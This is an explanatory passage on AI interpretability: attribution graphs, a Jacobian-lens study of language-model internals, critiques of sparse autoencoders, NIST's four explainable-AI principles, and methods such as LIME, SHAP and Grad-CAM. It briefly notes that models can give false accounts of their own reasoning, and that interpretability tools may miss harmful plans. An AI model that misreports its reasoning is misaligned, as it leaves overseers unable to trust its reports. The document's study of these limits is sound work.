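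Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The team's pruning program typically removes about 90% of the points, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, and researchers then group similar features by hand.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or memorised a similar sentence. Asking the model would not settle the matter, because models can give false accounts of their own reasoning. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce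 "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested the graph's predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the graph, because the model could easily have kept answering "Austin" if the Texas features had played no part.

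Lindsey and colleagues, who built the method, estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes. Even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model is doing.

Other groups have since used the method. Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* lets people build the graphs for models that already have transcoders. The original graphs did not show why attention moved information from one token to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) partly explains this by describing attention patterns in terms of features.

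### Reading the words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, another Anthropic team published a method that takes less compute and needs no autoencoder. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to say, immediately or later.

At each token, a language model carries a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The team calculated how a slight change to the list at an earlier layer would change the list at the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones:

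J = average of (change in the final list ÷ change in the list at this layer)

Each entry in J is a slope, like the slopes that training uses to adjust weights. Averaging these slopes over a thousand prompts removes most of what is peculiar to any one prompt. To read a state from the middle of the network, researchers multiply it by J, rescale the result, and apply the fixed table, which produces a ranked list of words. The team calls this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of slopes.

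Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of trials, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%.

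The spider direction might have worked only because it already partly encoded the answer, "8". To check this, the team compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer. The concept swaps took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model represented the animal before it computed the number of legs.

The directions that the lens finds account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's state, but they strongly affect what it reports. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category such as sports and name it. The team split each item's representation into the part that the lens captures and the rest. Swapping the captured part for another item's put the new item among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the team swapped the rest, which was more than 90% of the representation.

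A concept can also appear in the lens without affecting what the model is doing. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens in all these tasks, so an observer would have had to intervene to learn when the concept mattered.

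The team also removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, across a range of layers. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. According to a summary from Anthropic, it also still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts. Much of what a language model does therefore seems not to depend on the part that the lens can read.

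The lens has other limits. It has one direction per token, so it can show "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in a text) only as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Some later readings make no sense to the researchers, who have not measured how often this happens. They also don't claim that the lens would reveal every harmful plan, since a well-practised behaviour might not pass through these directions.

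Anthropic invited outside comments, published as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One commentator, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose parameters anyone can download. He was convinced that models store intermediate steps in a form the lens can partly read. But on some of his prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the worry about a trace of "8" may still apply in some cases. He also notes that the lens finds the variables a model uses but reveals little about how the model computes them.

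The paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness in the human brain. Nanda offers no strong opinion on that comparison, and the evidence that people can read these concepts doesn't depend on it.

### How much the tools miss

The features that researchers extract never reproduce the original network perfectly. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model on prompts where the original had predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model built from the transcoder chose the same token half the time. This figure probably understates the general match, because the test left out the easy predictions. However, errors build up from layer to layer.

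The error terms in an attribution graph correct the output on one prompt, but nobody can interpret them. An exact match on that prompt also doesn't prove that the two models work the same way, as the counting and comparing networks showed.

Some of the features an autoencoder finds may also come from the autoencoder rather than the network. In the two-unit layer, A and B together produce the state (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder can represent this state as A and B, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If it has a spare hidden unit, it can point that unit at (0.5, 0.87) and represent the state for a penalty of λ. The training objective can therefore favor a feature for "A and B together", which is not one of the three features the layer was built from.

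The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in these weights. In one comparison, on Meta's Llama 3 8B model, the runs shared only about 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up a network's activity but should not be treated as a complete list of what the network uses. This seems right. Their result undermines any claim to have catalogued everything in a network, but not the Texas experiment, in which changing the features had the predicted effect on the original model.

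Features that are real might still not be useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data (*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal states with labelled examples. The team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders for the time being.

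In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on many classification datasets. Classifiers built on autoencoder features sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but on average they did worse than logistic regression on the network's raw internal states. Adding these classifiers to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. The autoencoders at first looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods turned out to do similar work. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that they had wanted autoencoders to win, but early gains kept disappearing once they found a strong method for comparison. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on this project and the DeepMind one, so the two results are not fully independent.

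*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also lists some successes from earlier papers, in which researchers used autoencoder features to remove bias from a classifier and to find undesirable features in a model of human preferences. It notes that each of these papers studied a single example in detail and that some had weak comparisons.

To train a probe, someone must first choose a concept and collect labelled examples. Concept activation vectors, a method for explaining outputs, also start from a concept chosen by a person. The pneumonia team could have used a probe to look for asthma in their network, but they were worried about patterns they had not thought of. An autoencoder or a Jacobian lens might help someone notice such a pattern. The negative results on classification provide little evidence about this use, though its supporters still have to show that it works reliably.

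Some critics think the whole bottom-up programme is a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argue that deep networks are complex systems whose behaviour may not reduce to mechanisms short enough for a person to understand. They want researchers to start with large-scale patterns of activity instead of small components. The size of the pruned graphs supports their view, and Anthropic's team found no satisfying account for three-quarters of its prompts.

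Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology, where the microscope led to discoveries long before anyone had a complete theory of the cell. The comparison is a reason to value partial results, but it isn't evidence that a fuller account is possible. The Jacobian lens may be a better answer to Hendrycks and Hiscott, because it starts from the words a model can produce and still supports precise experiments on its internal states. Nanda calls sparse autoencoders useful but "somewhat limited and flawed", and thinks the same of the lens. He expects it to help investigators more with proposing explanations for a model's odd behaviour than with confirming them, and to produce many false positives.

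On some prompts, researchers can now identify a concept the network is using, change it, and correctly predict the new answer. The pneumonia team could not have done that in the 1990s. But no current method can list everything a large model has learned, or show that such a list leaves out nothing dangerous.

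## How did NIST arrive at its four principles, and what do they say?

NIST started with what people need from explanations, whereas interpretability researchers start with the inside of a network. Phillips and colleagues open their report with a co-author's father, who trusted his cancer treatment because his oncologist had explained it in a way he understood. They suggest that AI systems could support this kind of care by explaining their recommendations to doctors.

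### The problem as NIST saw it

People who are not told why an AI system made a decision may suspect that the system is biased or unfair, and Phillips and colleagues think this suspicion could slow society's acceptance of AI. They also cite the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and Article 13 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which require information about the reasoning behind decisions, including automated ones.

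NIST is a measurement agency, and there was no agreed way to measure an explanation. Face-recognition researchers had spent more than 25 years measuring how often their algorithms were right, but they had no comparable measures for explanations. When NIST released its draft principles, Phillips said in a news release, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability." He and his co-authors hoped the principles would at least show researchers what to measure.

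### From an executive order to a final report

In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI. According to Inside Privacy's *AI Update* (2019), the order required NIST to plan how the federal government would help develop technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. NIST submitted the plan that August. The order did not ask for principles of explanation, but NIST came to treat explainability as one part of trustworthy AI, along with accuracy, reliability, security and robustness.

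The principles first appeared in February 2020 in *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*, a paper on face recognition by two NIST researchers (Phillips and Przybocki, 2020). The researchers were thinking partly of forensic examiners, who have to tell a court how they decided that two images show the same face. As algorithms take over some of this work, examiners will also have to explain what the algorithm contributed.

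In August 2020, NIST published a draft, written with three more authors, that applied the principles to AI in general. NIST accepted comments until October 15. Its *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists 54 submissions, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Bank of America and from individuals including Cynthia Rudin.

NIST then held an online workshop from January 26 to 28, 2021. According to NIST's summary, 920 people registered and 563 attended. Three panels covered explanations at different stages of an AI system's life, the role of explainability in trustworthy AI, and risk management. Participants discussed the same topics in 42 smaller sessions. The final report, NISTIR 8312, came out in September 2021 with new sections on managing the risks of explanations and on evaluating them.

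### What the principles require

NIST defines an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. An output is a system's result or action, such as a loan decision, a list of recommended films or the steering of an automated car. The process is the design, procedures and workflow behind the system, including its documentation and information about the data its developers used.

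Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan application and attaches a page of technical statistics. The page satisfies the Explanation principle, which sets no standard of quality. The Meaningful principle requires the applicant to understand the explanation. A sentence such as "Your income is too low for a loan of this size" would probably meet that requirement.

But if the system had in fact relied on her postcode, the sentence about income would fail the Explanation Accuracy principle, however clear it was. It would fail even if the bank was right to reject her, because the accuracy of an explanation is separate from the accuracy of the decision.

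Under the Knowledge Limits principle, the system should not issue a decision if the bank built it for personal loans and she was applying on behalf of a company. It should also not issue one if her application was the right kind but the system's confidence in its answer was too low.

Phillips and colleagues treat the Explanation principle differently from the rest. A system must supply an explanation to count as explainable, and only then can anyone ask how good the explanation is. They describe the other three principles as fundamental properties of the explanations.

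A system that meets only the first principle has therefore achieved very little. Phillips and Przybocki say that a voice-recognition system could meet it by reporting a confidence score, and that this should be straightforward. They expect it to be much harder to decide who an explanation is for, and to prove by measurement that it gives the system's real reasons.

### How the wording changed

The table shortens the three versions of the principles but keeps the words that changed. The draft wording comes from an extract in ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* (2020).

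| Principle | Face-recognition paper, February 2020 | Draft, August 2020 | Final report, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Evidence or reason "for all decisions" | Evidence or reasons "for all outputs" | Evidence or reasons "for outputs and/or processes" |
| Meaningful ("Interpretable" in the first version) | Understandable and meaningful "to individual users" | Understandable "to individual users" | Understandable "to the intended consumer(s)" |
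| Explanation Accuracy | Explanations are "understandable, meaningful, and acceptable to individual users" | Explanation correctly reflects "the system's process for generating the output" | Explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output "and/or accurately reflects the system's process" |
| Knowledge Limits | System decides only under the conditions "it was designed and tested" for | System operates only under the conditions it was designed for *or* when it is confident enough | System operates only under the conditions it was designed for *and* when it is confident enough |

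The first definition of Explanation Accuracy looks like an editing mistake. It nearly repeats the definition of Interpretable, adding only that users should find the explanation acceptable. The rest of the paper makes clear that the principle is meant to require explanations that describe how the system reached its conclusion. Phillips and Przybocki give the example of a system that correctly identifies a car and says it did so because the object is the right size and has four wheels. If the system had instead matched the object to a model of car in its training data, the explanation would be plausible but wrong, and it could still have met the definition printed in the paper.

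The change from "all outputs" to "outputs and/or processes" has larger consequences. Several commenters had asked NIST to look beyond outputs. The Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, argued that meaningfully explainable AI requires more than explanations of outputs, and pointed to information about where the training data came from. The misleading asthma rule in the pneumonia study supports this argument, because it resulted from how the data were produced.

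However, the new wording is also easier to satisfy. Read literally, it would let a lender meet the Explanation principle with a document about how it built and tested its model, without telling any applicant why it had rejected her. If the document were accurate, it would meet Explanation Accuracy too. The Meaningful principle might rule it out, because Phillips and colleagues say an explanation's meaningfulness depends partly on whether it is relevant to the question. But the one-line definition of that principle requires only that the intended audience can understand the explanation.

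The final version of the Meaningful principle also has a narrower audience. In *MITRE Response to NIST Call for Comments*, Michael Hadjimichael (2020) of MITRE, a non-profit corporation, asked whether every individual had to understand an explanation, or perhaps only the engineers who debug the system. He suggested "intended users", which is close to the phrase NIST adopted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) objected that developers can hardly predict each person's experience and knowledge. It thought that tailoring explanations to groups, such as customers or regulators, might sometimes be more appropriate.

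The draft Knowledge Limits principle let a system answer if it was working under the conditions it was designed for "or" was sufficiently confident, and the final version changed "or" to "and". Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) also gives the draft wording with "or", so the word isn't a copying error in the extract. Suppose a system that identifies birds is shown an apple and is 95% confident that it is a robin. Under the draft, the system could answer because it was confident. It could also answer when shown a bird too blurred to identify, because it was designed for pictures of birds. With "and", it should decline to answer in both cases. NIST probably meant "and" all along, since a rule that lets a system call an apple a robin wouldn't protect users.

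The face-recognition paper had no condition about confidence. Its example was a system built for frontal views of faces, which should alert its operators instead of comparing two faces seen from other angles.

### Does Knowledge Limits belong with the others?

Hadjimichael objected that Knowledge Limits, unlike Meaningful and Explanation Accuracy, is "not truly a property of an explanation". Knowledge Limits requires a system to control its own use. He recommended that NIST consider whether the principle was necessary, and doubted that every system could follow it.

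He seems right about the wording. An explanation can be clear or accurate, but it can't operate only under certain conditions. A system that switched off whenever its confidence was low would satisfy the one-line definition of Knowledge Limits without explaining anything.

NIST kept the principle, and Phillips and colleagues give an example that connects it to explanation. When their bird classifier is given an image of an apple, it returns a message that it found no bird and so cannot give an answer. They count this message as both an answer and an explanation. If the image shows a bird but is too blurred, the system can report that instead. The user learns from either message why the system did not name a species.

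The final report describes the principle inconsistently. In the definition, a system *operates* only within its limits. In a later passage it *identifies and declares* cases outside them, and in the conclusion it *expresses* its limits. Hadjimichael had pointed out a similar inconsistency in the draft, noting that enforcing a limit is harder than expressing one. A bird classifier that named a species and added "this may not be a bird" would express its limits but not enforce them.

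Phillips and colleagues also write that the principles do not concern how people use a system during deployment, which is hard to reconcile with the principle about when a system may operate.

Knowledge Limits still belongs among the principles because, as Phillips and colleagues observe, the other three assume that the system is working within the scope of its design. An explanation could clearly and accurately identify the patches of red that led a bird classifier to call an apple a robin, but the answer would still be useless. Knowledge Limits is better understood as a condition for relying on a system's answers and explanations than as a property of the explanations.

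### Purposes and styles

Different people may need different explanations of the same output. Phillips and Przybocki illustrate this with a face-recognition match in a criminal case. A police officer deciding whether to bring someone in for questioning may need only brief support for the match. A detective needs more to justify an arrest. A jury may need to hear how well the system performs under similar conditions, explained in ordinary language, and a convict preparing an appeal may want every detail.

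The draft listed five types of explanation, which were meant to benefit the user, encourage acceptance by society, show compliance with regulations, help developers or benefit the system's owner. The AI policy committee of IEEE-USA, the American arm of a professional association for engineers, found these types overlapping and circular. A "user benefit" explanation, for instance, was one that informs the user. In the same comments, IEEE (2020) proposed five other types, covering the rationale for a decision, the people responsible, the data, the evidence of safety and the likely impact. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said NIST's types were reasons for giving an explanation rather than types of explanation.

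The final report describes explanations by their purpose and style instead. Its abstract still mentions "five categories of explanation", apparently a leftover from the draft. The purpose is the reason someone wants an explanation, or the question it should answer. A developer may be looking for an error, while a regulator may want to know whether the system meets a legal requirement. Microsoft had asked NIST to organise the whole report around people and their goals, and to say whether "user" meant the person using AI to make a decision or the person affected by it.

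Style covers the level of detail, the degree of interaction and the format. Detail can range from one line in an alert to a long technical report. The format can be text, speech or a picture. It can also be a siren or flashing light, which can reach people who aren't expecting an explanation.

For interaction, Phillips and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- A declarative explanation answers a fixed question, as when a loan system prints its reasons with every decision.
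- One-way interaction lets a person choose the question, for example by selecting which factors to display in a graph.
- Two-way interaction works like a conversation, in which the system can also ask for clarification or suggest other questions.

In 2021, NIST knew of no system that explained its outputs through two-way interaction. Chatbots can now discuss their outputs with users, though the reasons they give may be false.

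NIST's example of a suitable short explanation is a US National Weather Service alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" "Take Action!" is the alert and "Tornado Warning" is the explanation. The explanation leaves out why forecasters issued the warning, so it might score badly on some measures of accuracy, but a wide audience can understand it and act quickly. A little more information might help persuade people who have stopped responding after too many false alarms. An engineer debugging a system may need a long, technical account of its internal steps and time to study it.

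The tornado example shows that NIST uses "accuracy" to mean both completeness and truth. The warning is incomplete but true, whereas the explanation that mentioned the car's four wheels was false. A single accuracy score could rate them equally, though only the false one would mislead someone about how the system works. Phillips and colleagues do allow for different measures in different situations. They compare a short explanation to a neuroscience professor's account of a new finding, which will have less detail for an undergraduate than for a colleague but can still be entirely true.

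### The risks of giving explanations

Explanations can also cause harm, and Phillips and colleagues discuss risks of each principle. For example, several explanations together could reveal a company's trade secret.

Suppose a bank adds an applicant's income, in thousands of dollars, to five times their years in their current job, and approves anyone whose total is at least 60. One rejected applicant has an income of 40 and two years in her job. The bank writes to her that she would have needed an income of 50. Another has an income of 30 and four years in his job, and the bank writes to him that he would have needed 40. If the two applicants compare their letters and guess that the bank adds up weighted factors, they can work out the whole rule. Two more years in a job lowered the required income by 10, so each year is worth 5, and the threshold is 50 + 5 × 2 = 60.

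Reconstructing a deep network would take far more explanations. Phillips and colleagues ask how many explanations a user would need to understand a system, but they don't give a number. They note that it may depend on the scope of each explanation.

A more meaningful explanation may also give an attacker more insight into a system's weaknesses. But people may ignore an explanation that means nothing to them, or fail to recognise it as an explanation. Descriptions of a system's limits can also reveal how it works, especially when combined with other explanations.

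Inaccurate explanations carry a different danger because people may act on them. Phillips and colleagues give the example of an examiner comparing two faces after an algorithm has indicated which parts of the face are useful. A wrong explanation could lead the examiner to the wrong decision. In court, a false account of how an algorithm predicted that a defendant would be rearrested could contribute to a miscarriage of justice.

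The severity of these risks depends partly on the audience. A company can show its own developers details that it would not give to customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce suggested that in some cases companies could disclose information to a few experts or regulators instead of the public. This would protect trade secrets, but an applicant rejected by a bank would have to trust the experts and might still not know the reason.

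### Which systems the principles cover

Industry groups worried most that NIST wanted every AI system to explain itself. The draft said the Explanation principle "obligates" systems to supply reasons, and both the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and ITI (2020), a trade association for technology companies, thought the word was too strong. ITI argued that an app that turns a profile picture into a Renaissance portrait probably needs no explanation, while a medical diagnosis or a mortgage decision does. It also warned that people would stop reading explanations that were too long or detailed.

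The final report says that some AI systems may not need explanations. It applies the principles to systems that are "intended or required to be explainable", and drops the word "obligates" from its description of the Explanation principle. Phillips and colleagues write that the principles cover all AI techniques, so they apply to programs with hand-written rules as well as deep networks.

This scope answers the objection about the portrait app, but it leaves others to make the hardest choice, which is deciding which systems ought to be explainable. If no law or customer requires a lender to give reasons, and the lender never intended to, the principles don't apply to its system, even though the system's decisions may matter a great deal to applicants.

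NIST rejected or only partly adopted some other requests. The IEEE policy committee called the four principles "at times overlapping, inconsistent, and ill-defined". It wanted to replace them with a list of what a system should be able to explain about its inputs, processing and outputs, and how it should deliver those explanations. NIST kept the principles, although its definition of "process" now covers data and design. It also kept a section comparing AI with human decision-makers, which the committee had asked it to rewrite or remove because the evidence seemed one-sided.

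ITI wanted NIST to call the four items "attributes", since policymakers might treat "principles" as final, but NIST kept the word "principles". ITI also asked NIST to make clear that nobody should use them yet to test or certify products, because they were not quantifiable and might give buyers false confidence. Phillips and colleagues expect the principles to change as the field develops, and describe them as a roadmap for future measurement.

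## How can a system supply reasons for its output?

NIST's Explanation principle requires only that a system give some evidence or reasons for its output, and according to Phillips and Przybocki, these need not make sense. Phillips and colleagues kept the definition broad so that it would fit many kinds of system. Leaving the quality of explanations to the other principles also helps with measurement, because if one principle covered everything, a system with a clear but false explanation would fail in the same way as a system with none.

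The principle rules out a system that returns an answer and keeps no reasons for it, such as a bank's voice-recognition system that outputs only "true" or "false". A system doesn't have to show its reasons to the user, because under NIST's wording it can "contain" them instead. A company phone that unlocks by recognising a face could store its evidence for a later security audit. The definition doesn't clearly exclude a raw list of a network's parameters, but if that counted as evidence, almost every system would pass.

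Developers can supply reasons for a system's output by building a self-interpretable model, which people can read directly, or by using a separate tool to produce a post-hoc explanation of any model.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin gives an example of a readable model in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

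- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list explains both the whole model and each prediction. For a 30-year-old with five prior offences, the third rule gives the reason.

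A program called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Søgaard's formula for summarising a network also penalises length, but CORELS shortens the model itself, so there is no separate, longer model for the short version to misrepresent. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS found it for the Florida data in under a minute.

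Another program, RiskSLIM, produces points tables like those doctors use. In Rudin's example, someone released from prison at 20 with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for their age. Two points correspond to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years.

A generalised additive model (GAM) is more flexible. It learns a curve for each input variable and adds up the values. To follow a prediction for a patient aged 70 with a pulse of 110, a doctor would look up one number on the age curve and one on the pulse curve. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used version of the model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records, also includes the joint effects of some pairs of variables. A doctor could check 50 curves one at a time, although nobody could hold them all in mind at once.

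### Explaining a model after the fact

Post-hoc methods answer different questions, and some need more access to the model than others.

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which parts of this input pushed the output up or down? | The model's outputs for altered inputs |
| SHAP | How far did each part of this input move the output from the average? | The model's outputs for altered inputs, and typical data |
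| Counterfactual | What change to the input would have changed the output? | The model's outputs for altered inputs |
| Grad-CAM | Which region of this image counted towards this label? | Activity and slopes inside the network |
| Influence functions | Which training examples did most to produce this output? | Parameters, slopes and training data |
| Concept activation vectors | Does a concept, such as stripes, affect how the network labels a class of images? | Activity and slopes inside the network, and examples of the concept |

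Concept activation vectors give a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves in general. The other methods give local explanations, usually of one output at a time.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It imitates a complicated model with a simple one, but only for inputs similar to the one it is explaining. It works as follows:

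1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make thousands of copies of the input, each with some parts removed at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
5. Pick a small number of parts, such as ten, and fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the parts that are present.

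The weights of this linear model are the explanation. NIST's summary of LIME gives logistic regression as the default simple model, but Ribeiro and colleagues fit an ordinary linear model to the classifier's probabilities. The summary also gives black as the default replacement for missing image patches, while the original paper uses grey.

One of the paper's examples is a classifier that sorts online posts by whether they are about atheism or Christianity. It correctly classified 94% of the posts held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. After the team removed many of the misleading words, the retrained classifier did worse on the original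 test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). LIME revealed a problem that the accuracy score didn't show, much as the readable rule about asthma did in the pneumonia study.

The team also built a deliberately bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its training photographs had snow behind it, and no husky did. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. This was an easy case for LIME because snow fills a patch of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME could not explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour isn't confined to any one patch.

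### SHAP and the loan applicant

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the input variables as the players and the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output as the payoff.

Suppose a bank's model uses only income and payment history to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. Its average estimate is 0.30, but its estimate for one applicant is 0.80. The average is 0.40 for people with her income and 0.50 for people with her payment history. SHAP starts from 0.30, adds the two facts in each possible order, and averages the change each fact makes to the estimate.

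| Order | Rise due to income | Rise due to payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Payment history first | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Average | ½(0.10 + 0.30) = 0.20 | ½(0.20 + 0.40) = 0.30 |

The two averages add up to 0.50, the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.80. The order matters because the variables interact. Her payment history raises the estimate by 0.20 on its own, but by 0.40 when the model already has her income.

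For a model with n variables, the contribution of variable i is

sum over every set S of the other variables of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of variables in S, and v(S) is the average output when only the variables in S are known. With two variables, each fraction is ½. With 30 variables there are more than a billion sets, so SHAP programs usually approximate the answer. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to altered inputs, as LIME does, but weights those inputs so that the result approaches the Shapley values.

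Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions and the starting value add up to the output, a missing variable gets zero, and a variable's contribution never falls if the model changes so that the variable adds at least as much to every combination of the other variables. LIME doesn't guarantee that its weights add up this way. A linear model fitted to the four loan figures, with equal weight on each, also gives 0.20 for income and 0.30 for payment history, but it starts from 0.25 instead of 0.30, so its total is 0.75, not 0.80.

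The proof doesn't specify how to calculate the averages. Lundberg and Lee define them using people who share the known values, but often assume the variables are independent to make the calculation easier. Income and payment history probably aren't independent, so a SHAP program that makes this assumption could give an applicant different reasons from one that doesn't.

### Counterfactuals

The Shapley values compare the applicant with the average applicant, so they don't show her how to get a loan. For example, the 0.30 for payment history doesn't mean that a perfect record would lower her estimate by 0.30. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have led to a different decision.

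Suppose the bank refuses anyone with an estimate above 0.50, and she earns $28,000 and has missed three payments. A program changes one detail of her application at a time and reruns the model. The estimate falls to 0.45 with one missed payment instead of three, and to 0.48 with an income of $45,000 instead of $28,000. The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with two fewer missed payments, or with $17,000 more income.

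NIST describes a good counterfactual as one that stays as close as possible to the original input, but someone has to decide whether two missed payments are a smaller change than $17,000. She can't undo a missed payment, but she might be about to start a better job. Rudin objects to counterfactuals partly because the smallest change may differ from person to person, and the bank's database may not contain the facts needed to identify it.

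### Methods that look inside the network

Grad-CAM, one of the most popular ways to make a saliency map, works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter in a layer produces a map of where its pattern appears. Grad-CAM takes the maps from a late layer and calculates how much the score for a label, such as "dog", would rise if the value at each point in a map increased slightly. It averages the results over each map to get that map's weight, then adds up the weighted maps.

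Suppose Grad-CAM combines two maps with weights of 2 and −1. At the dog's head, the maps have strengths of 3 and 1, so the total is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. At the sofa behind it, the strengths are 1 and 4, so the total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the photograph, which highlights the head but not the sofa.

Phillips and Przybocki consider such maps too coarse for face recognition, which requires more precise explanations. Rudin objects that a map shows which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. In her example, the maps of a dog photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Researchers often show only the map for the correct label, which hides this problem.

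Influence functions trace an output back to the training data. For example, a model that always predicts the average of its training answers would output 0.5 if those answers were 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Without the third example it would output 0.25, so that example raised the output by 0.25. Retraining a deep network for every training example would take far too long. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang's method instead estimates an example's effect by calculating how the parameters would shift if that example counted slightly more, and how that shift would change the output. If the estimates were reliable, a doctor could use them to look up the past patients who most affected a diagnosis, but Søgaard doubts that they are.

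Concept activation vectors test whether a network uses a concept that a person has chosen. To find out whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", a researcher runs pictures of striped things and some random pictures through the network and records the state of one layer. A linear classifier then finds the direction in that layer that best separates the two groups. This direction is the concept activation vector. The researcher then checks, for many photographs of zebras, whether moving the layer's state slightly in that direction would raise the "zebra" score. If it would for 80 photographs out of 100, the concept scores 0.8.

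### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin advises against using black boxes for high-stakes decisions, partly because explanations of them are unreliable. She argues that if an explanation matched a black box in every case, nobody would need the black box, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and users can't tell which ones.

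This argument works well against simplified copies of a model, but less well against other kinds of explanation. For example, the bank can run its model again to check whether one missed payment would have changed the decision. An explanation based on that check is incomplete, but it can be entirely true.

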